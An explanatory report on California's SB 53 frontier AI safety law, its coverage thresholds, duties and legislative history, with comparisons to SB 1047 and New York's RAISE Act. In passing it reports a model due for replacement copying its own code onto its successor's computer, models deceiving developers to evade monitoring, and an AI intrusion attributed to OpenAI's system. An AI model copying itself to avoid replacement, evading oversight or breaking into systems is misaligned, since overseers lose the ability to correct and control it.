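# California's Frontier AI Safety Law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act

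## What the California law requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that sets safety rules for the few companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest of them must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe. They must also tell the state about certain serious incidents, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

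Newsom called the law "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" in the signing announcement, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June, but it still awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, as the law firm O’Melveny noted in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Hochul signed it in December.

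Critics say California enacted its law first by giving up safety and liability provisions that would have strengthened it. The day after the signing, the San Francisco Public Press pointed to lower fines, a narrower duty to report stolen models and the removal of a requirement for outside audits. It suggested that New York's bill may have withstood the companies' lobbying better.

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024 and then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Wiener based the new bill on their report, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to put the law into practice, sets out the reasoning. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if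 they wait. Making companies disclose what they know about the risks gives later lawmakers information to act on. On this view, SB 53 is largely a way to produce evidence, which helps explain why so many of its duties require companies to write something down and send or publish it.

### Which developers the law covers

Two numbers decide who must do what: the computing power that went into a model, and the revenue of the company that trained it.

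California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. The law therefore doesn't cover a system that only predicts how proteins fold or recommends films, however much computing was used to train it.

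The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Computing used to run the finished model for customers does not count because it is not part of training.

A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Because intended computing counts, a developer can come under the law at the start of a training run, before any frontier model exists. This computing requirement appears to exclude a company that adjusts somebody else's frontier model with a modest amount of further training, although the text does not expressly address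 that case.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A laboratory with little revenue of its own therefore counts as large if it belongs to a big technology group.

The statute names no companies, and outside counts of those that pass both tests differ. The San Francisco Public Press listed five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at roughly five to eight and includes Microsoft. The disagreement is not surprising, because the computing used to train a model is often harder to look up than a company's revenue. The list of five is safer, and it also matches the companies that, according to the Future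 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the newspaper went too far in writing that the law regulates only these five, since a developer that passes only the computing test still has several duties.

Suppose a start-up uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first training run of a general-purpose model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the start-up has trained a frontier model. Its revenue last year was $80 million and it has no parent company, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. The table lists its obligations and those it would have with revenue above $500 million.

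| Subject | The start-up, at $80 million | The same company, above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Must write, publish and follow one |
| Transparency report | Seven basic facts about the model | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Regular summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
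| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or its management | The same, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

In the last row, the start-up must report a critical safety incident, but the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face that penalty for failing to report. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, observes that a company must publish basic information about its model even before it has any revenue, while most of the reporting begins at $500 million. That is accurate, but a small developer's duties are less enforceable than the word "requires" suggests.

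If the start-up's revenue reached $600 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer in 2027, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. The change would probably come sooner if a large technology company bought the start-up, because the buyer's revenue would count as an affiliate's.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill in nearly final form, gives the usual reason for using computing power as the test: progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the most capable models at any time tend to be those trained with the most computing power. The analysis also cites projections that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times the training computing power of 2023, and that the figure would grow to 10,000 times by 2030. If growth of that kind continues, a threshold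 fixed at 10^26 will fall further behind the frontier and cover developers the legislature did not have in mind.

The opposite worry is that a smaller company might build a dangerous model with less computing. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that such models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that the European Union's computing thresholds are lower and that its regulators can designate smaller models directly.

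By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department invited public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It can only recommend changes, so the numerical thresholds in those definitions stay the same until the legislature passes another law.

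### Catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 refers to catastrophic risk. The law defines the term narrowly, and a risk must satisfy both parts of the definition.

The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the scale of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident.

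The other part is the way in which the harm comes about. In that incident, the model must be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
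- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage could foreseeably result. Some published summaries make this link between conduct and harm unclear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists the casualty figure and the kinds of conduct as separate items, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

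The committee's analysis gave legislators examples of AI's dangers. On biological weapons, it describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training used chatbots to find four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with detailed protocols for making them. On loss of control, it cites an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. On chemical weapons, it cites researchers who altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity and had 40,000 candidate warfare agents six hours later. SB 53 would probably not cover that system, however, because a specialized drug-design tool is not a general-purpose model.

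Four exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. If a chatbot repeats a passage from a public chemistry textbook, the developer need not treat that as a catastrophic risk. The other exclusions are lawful activity of the federal government, harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and loss in the value of equity.

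If a model working on its own stole $1.2 billion from bank accounts in one operation, the harm would fall within the definition, because the conduct would be theft and the loss is above the threshold. If a model instead produced a false report that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the harm would fall outside it, because a fall in share value does not count as property damage. If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 people in 60 unrelated conversations, those deaths would also fall outside, because there was no single incident. If a gang closely directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack would seem to fall outside the second kind of conduct, which covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight.

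SB 53 also leaves out several kinds of harm that people commonly associate with AI. The committee's analysis follows an international scientific report in dividing the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, market concentration and damage to privacy. The law covers only the most serious cases of malicious use and malfunction, and no systemic risks. CSIS found that all the current US state bills it compared have high casualty or damage thresholds like SB 53's, whereas the EU's rules extend to large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental harm.

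### Critical safety incidents

Catastrophic risk concerns what might happen. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, and the statute recognizes four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
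4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards with further training, which is why theft of the weights is first on the list.

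The first three kinds all require actual harm. Stealing a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident under this definition if the thief has not yet hurt anybody with them. It is also not a critical safety incident if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers, as long as nobody dies or suffers bodily injury and the damage stays below the catastrophic level.

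Only the fourth kind can occur without a victim, and it must meet three conditions. First, the model must deceive the developer; deceiving a customer or a stranger does not count. Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers and outside researchers run many such evaluations, which could otherwise lead to many reports to the state. This exception would also cover the experiment with the self-copying model. Third, the behavior must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, since nobody else will normally know about the event.

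These limits became important in 2026. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not cover an intrusion by OpenAI's AI, and that Wiener called the omission a mistake.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a second, slightly broader definition. It covers theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt, and includes foundation models below the computing threshold. An employee may therefore be responsible for a risk that the chapter covers, even though the employer would not have to report it if it occurred.

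### The frontier AI framework

The main duty on large frontier developers is to write, carry out, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. bringing national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
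3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, including what triggers a revision and how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
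7. protecting unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject on the list, but it does not set the capability thresholds, choose the tests or fix a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. According to the Assembly committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For example, the fifth subject requires a developer to address its use of third parties, but CSIS reads the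 final text as leaving outside assessment optional, and a company that wrote that it used no outside assessors would probably have satisfied the item. The duties do not include an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework and the law.

The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework commits the company to finishing a particular test before any release, and the company releases a model first and tests it afterwards, the company has broken California law even though no statute mentions that test. A large developer therefore writes many of the rules it must follow, and the state's attorney general can enforce them.

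A weakness of this arrangement is that a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise little and in general terms. The Future of Life Institute's review of company practice in mid-2026 found that the new frameworks were fuller than the old ones but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions. This gives the concern some support, though the gaps may predate SB 53 rather than result from it. Singer and colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

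Companies were publishing such documents before the law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, traces the practice to September 2023, when several companies began publishing voluntarily. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published policies by December 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the five companies on the newspaper's list. The legislature acknowledged these voluntary efforts in its findings but said that not every developer was reporting consistently or sufficiently. For a company that already had a policy, the main change on January 1, 2026 was that dropping or ignoring it became illegal.

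A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This clause does not prevent changes that loosen the framework, so a developer may remove a commitment it finds inconvenient if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The 30-day period also seems to allow a company to operate under the new version before the public can read it.

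### Transparency reports and internal use

A framework covers a company's overall practice, while a transparency report covers one model. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include in its transparency report its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. A company could compile this information in an afternoon, and none of it is a finding about the model's dangers.

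Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. Outsiders can then compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it reports doing for a particular model. The law does not require developers to publish the underlying tests. It encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it.

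Developers may include the same information in a system card or model card instead of publishing a separate document. These cards are reports on a model's abilities and tests that several companies already issued with each release. Developers may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive material from documents they publish under the law.

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means giving someone outside the company access to use it, change it, copy it or combine it with other software. Giving the model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can send an unfinished model to testers without first publishing a report. Using the model inside the company does not count either. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for many months, to write code or do research, without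 publishing a report on it.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Developers file these summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

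The duty covers the assessments that a company makes. The statute sets no minimum number or depth for these assessments, but the company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that description. How much Cal OES learns about unreleased models therefore depends largely on what each developer has committed to examine.

### Reporting incidents

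All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. A company that discovers an incident late still has 15 days from discovery to report it.

A developer has only 24 hours to disclose an incident if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES. For example, if a model had helped someone make a pathogen and a release seemed close, the developer would first contact an authority that could stop the release.

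The official form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymous and combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

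An unusual provision in this part of the law lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does, and failing to meet that standard becomes a violation of the California law. The provision covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a framework and transparency reports. Tran, who calls the arrangement a new form of "cooperative AI federalism", describes it as though it covered the state's requirements generally. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a much broader rule, under which compliance with federal or international frameworks would count as compliance with state rules.

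SB 53 pre-empts any city or county measure adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, cannot pass its own ordinance on the subject.

### False statements

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are further prohibited from making such statements about how they have implemented their frameworks or whether they have complied with them. On its face, the ban would cover a blog post or a remark in an interview as well as the documents the law requires.

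There is an exception for a statement that the developer made both in good faith and reasonably under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot give useful help with biological weapons, and outside researchers later show that it can. If the company had run serious tests and reported them honestly, the exception should protect it. If its executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the model, the statement would have been made in good faith, but the company would have trouble showing that it was reasonable.

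This ban covers some conduct that the other duties do not. A company can satisfy the law with a minimal framework and brief summaries, but it may not describe minimal precautions as thorough.

### CalCompute

SB 53 also sets up a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency, a provision that places no duties on developers. The consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others outside the big companies the computing power needed for AI work. The provision was to take effect only once the legislature funded it, and the 2026 state budget included no money for it. An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The group expects to report by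 January 1, 2027, the date the law set for the official plan.

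## From the vetoed 2024 bill to the narrower 2025 law

SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have required them to take some specific measures against it and barred them from releasing a model that was too dangerous. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law's supporters largely accept that description, and Wiener told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch". They disagree with critics about whether a stronger bill could have become law and how much a law should demand while the risks are still poorly understood.

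### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with about 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Starting before training, a developer would have had to write a full set of safety protocols, secure the model against intruders, take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm (the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters), and be able to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous.

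Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm or materially help someone else cause it. It would have had to keep the results and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not have released it.

The bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards, issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and updated by regulation which models the law covered. The attorney general could have read a developer's records without redactions and asked a court to stop a violation, and could have sued for damages and penalties if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

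Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offense, and up to 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million, about the minimum for the bill to apply, would have risked a fine of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. Companies that run large computing clusters would also have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000 for failing to do so. SB 53 has no such rule, but it keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute and, in changed form, its protection of whistleblowers.

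### The argument over SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

The case for SB 1047 was that some harms are too large to address only after they happen. The committee quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make it too late to act. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has reason to want a ban on releasing the most dangerous models, because a reporting requirement helps only if somebody acts on the report in time.

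Opponents worried more about regulating too early. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered against the bill. Business groups objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic, in its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill. SB 1047 also posed a practical difficulty because it depended on someone being able to tell reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. People who later commented on the working group's draft report complained that evaluators of AI models had no agreed standards and often could not get access to the models.

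Newsom raised three main objections in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

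In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols had to be adopted, and that the consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". He also rejected the idea that only the federal government should deal with such risks.

Given the objections in this veto message, SB 53 is a slightly odd bill for the same governor to have signed. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so it is at least as open to the complaint about ignoring small, dangerous models. It takes no more account of where a model is used than SB 1047 did. SB 53 does address the third objection, because a law that requires companies to provide information depends much less on knowing beforehand which safeguards work.

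### The working group's report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to produce the evidence-based advice he had found missing. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, without endorsing any bill.

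The principle of "trust but verify" meant letting companies choose how to manage the risks while requiring them to disclose what they do and letting outsiders check it. The group argued for disclosure by citing tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. It also cited energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted lasting harm, and argued that independent experts with access to that work could have helped governments decide sooner.

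The group's recommendations, as the committee quotes them in its July and September analyses, fall under five heads:

- **Disclosure.** Developers should reveal the risks they find, what they do about them, and the reasoning by which they conclude that a model is safe enough.
- **Outside assessment.** A developer can disclose only what it knows, and developers alone do not fully understand the technology. Outsiders are more numerous and more varied, and they have no commercial ties to the company.
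- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report adverse events, and users should be able to.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection might extend beyond reports of lawbreaking, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.
- **Scope.** Computing power works best as a cheap first filter, and lawmakers should be able to change any threshold quickly. The group warned against tests based on the size of the company. These could miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that were merely trying out AI.

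The group also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. Some of its evidence that this danger was growing came from the developers. Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

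SB 53 follows the group's advice fairly closely on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. It departs from that advice on outside assessment, on tests of company size and on thresholds that can change quickly. The amendments finalized all three departures.

### SB 53 from January to September 2025

The legislature amended SB 53 seven times, according to the list of versions in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). For the first half of the year, the bill was modest, containing whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the first Senate committee to analyze it had received no letters of opposition. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28.

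On July 8, three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener added the transparency rules. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol (the forerunner of the frontier AI framework) and a report on each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, under Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then made the bill stronger. Its analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), contains a marked-up text showing the amendments Wiener had accepted. They added independent audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers and a scale of fines. Developers would have to state the capability thresholds they used, report to the attorney general when a model first crossed one, and disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model they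 controlled. SB 1047 would have required them to maintain that ability, not just disclose whether they had it. Another July amendment narrowed the bill by adding a revenue test of $100 million, which exempted smaller companies.

From there SB 53 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. Twice a year the committee decides in private which of the costlier bills will reach the floor, and this time SB 53 was one of about 260 under consideration. On August 29 the committee approved SB 53 11–1 with amendments. According to CalMatters' copy of the official summaries, the version printed on September 2 no longer contained the audit provisions, which had been in the bill for less than seven weeks.

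The much larger rewrite came on September 5, a week before the final votes. It replaced the safety and security protocol with the frontier AI framework, split developers into two classes by revenue, and sent incident reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general. The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, had asked for eight staff and about $2 million a year to run its part of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis, reports an estimate that Cal OES's costs might also reach the low millions, so cost does not obviously explain the switch between agencies.

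The privacy committee held a second hearing on September 11 and approved the new text 12–1. The Assembly passed it on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29–8 on September 13.

The Assembly's vote on SB 53 was 59–7. Plural Policy and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) both give this count and cite the page of the Assembly's journal. LegiScan also lists 14 members as not voting, which brings the total to 80, the size of the chamber. The Senate's analysts reported 45–7, noting that the roll call was not yet available, and the San Francisco Public Press reported 57–7. These lower figures are probably early counts, since Assembly members can add their votes after the roll closes.

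### What the amendments changed

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table is based on that list. The middle column gives the text after the committee's July amendments, when the bill was at its strongest.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
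| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explained why some posed no material risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Dangerous conduct | A separate list of "dangerous capabilities", including assisting a cyberattack | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk; a cyberattack counts only without meaningful human oversight |
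| Exemptions from catastrophic risk | None | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, loss of equity value and others |
| Safety plan and model reports | Plan "in specific detail"; full results and reasoning for each model | Description of the developer's approach; summaries for each model; basic facts only from smaller developers |
| Critical safety incidents | Several kinds reportable before anyone is hurt | Most kinds reportable only after harm |
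| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| City and county rules on the subject | Allowed | Overridden if adopted since January 1, 2025 |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |

The list is reliable on what became weaker, but it omits changes that made the bill broader or firmer. The final law gives every frontier developer some duties, whereas the July text gave none to developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The revenue test now counts affiliates' revenue, which the July wording did not mention. The final law also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its own plan, while the July text required it only to "write, implement" and publish one.

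In July, the privacy committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups, citing a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules that month. The September rewrite raised the threshold to $500 million. The final law therefore exempts a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue from publishing a detailed safety plan and the results of its risk assessments, both of which the July text would have required.

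Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The most pointed criticism came from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They argued that risk depends on what a model can do, regardless of who made it, and quoted the working group's warning against size tests. They have a point about DeepSeek. But somebody has to measure risk before a law can use it as a test, and the same groups had objected in July to letting the attorney general decide who was covered. They suggested that the law could instead refer to national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, which they expected others to develop.

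The July text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer every year, starting in 2027. The attorney general could have added only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and would have had to ask the legislature for authority over anyone else. The business groups argued that the legislature should make such an important decision, and that an office without technical expertise should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over it.

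Under the final law, only the legislature can change the definitions, as they wanted. This is more democratic, but it makes the law slower to adapt than SB 1047, with its board, could have been. The governor signed it even though he had written in his veto message for SB 1047 that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so the bill covered more possible disasters. The committee's marked-up text shows that this was one of the July amendments, though the San Francisco Public Press dates it to September 5. Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where the number 100 came from and told him it seemed like a lot. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said "We had to pick a number," and nobody has given a technical reason for either figure.

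In July the business groups asked that the ban on false statements apply only to statements made intentionally, or at least intentionally or recklessly. The final law has a narrower exception, for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable. An honest but careless falsehood can therefore still break the law, which it would not have done under the groups' wording.

The clause overriding city and county measures first appeared in the September 5 text. The committee listed it among the changes but gave no reason for it. A single statewide rule is easier for companies to follow, and little may be lost in practice, because few cities have the staff to supervise a frontier developer. The clause covers measures adopted on or after January 1, 2025, so it also cancels any adopted while the bill was still before the legislature.

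### Who wanted what

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labor unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and dozens of AI safety and consumer organizations supported it. The Senate's analysts listed eight opponents on September 9, 2025, compared with 165 in 2024, though all eight were associations that speak for many companies.

Anthropic was the only developer to support the bill publicly. It was not on the committee's July list of supporters but appears on the September list. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international rules to be enough to satisfy the bill. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political action committee to resist AI regulation.

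It is much harder to say who asked for which edit. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. In a September 17 interview, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff who had been involved in particular line edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

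The letter that the Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent in July, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, offers some indirect evidence. Many of its requests match the September text. The groups wanted the legislature to:

- drop the demand for "specific detail" in safety plans;
- let developers rely on their existing model cards and publish only high-level summaries;
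- keep contractors out of the definition of an employee;
- merge the overlapping definitions of risk and capability;
- remove the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which had let harms from several events count together;
- exclude publicly available information and contributions that were not material.

All of this happened, but the match does not prove that the letter caused the edits. The governor's office or Anthropic may have asked for the same things, and Wiener may have found some of the arguments persuasive. Merging the definitions, for instance, also made the bill easier to read.

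The groups asked for a test based on risk instead of company size, a 60-day period to correct violations before any fine, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and clear relief for developers whose models other people modify. They were still asking for all four in September and did not get them. Their letter cannot explain the removal of audits or the lower fine, because the committee added the audits and the dollar amounts after the groups wrote it. The letter as printed also does not ask for an override of local rules. There is no public evidence of who requested these three changes.

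### The defense of the narrowing and the case against it

The best argument for the narrower bill is that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, so it never became law. SB 53's backers needed a text that he would sign, and his office took part in the talks over it. When he signed it, his office praised the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while allowing innovation to continue.

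This argument is plausible but hard to test. Votes in the legislature do not seem to have been the obstacle, since the privacy committee passed the July text with no votes against it and the final bill passed by a wide margin. The governor or the leaders of the Appropriations Committee might have blocked the July version, but neither has said publicly that it would have failed. If the aim was to win over industry, the results were mixed. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed unless he made more.

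Supporters also defended the law's light burden as good policy. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. In its letter, Anthropic argued for a legal requirement because competition gives each company a growing incentive to cut back its safety work and disclosures as models become more powerful, and a law that binds all of them removes the advantage of doing so. This reasoning is sound for commitments that a company has already published, but it is weaker once the company wants to drop one, because SB 53 allows that as long as the company publishes the change and a justification.

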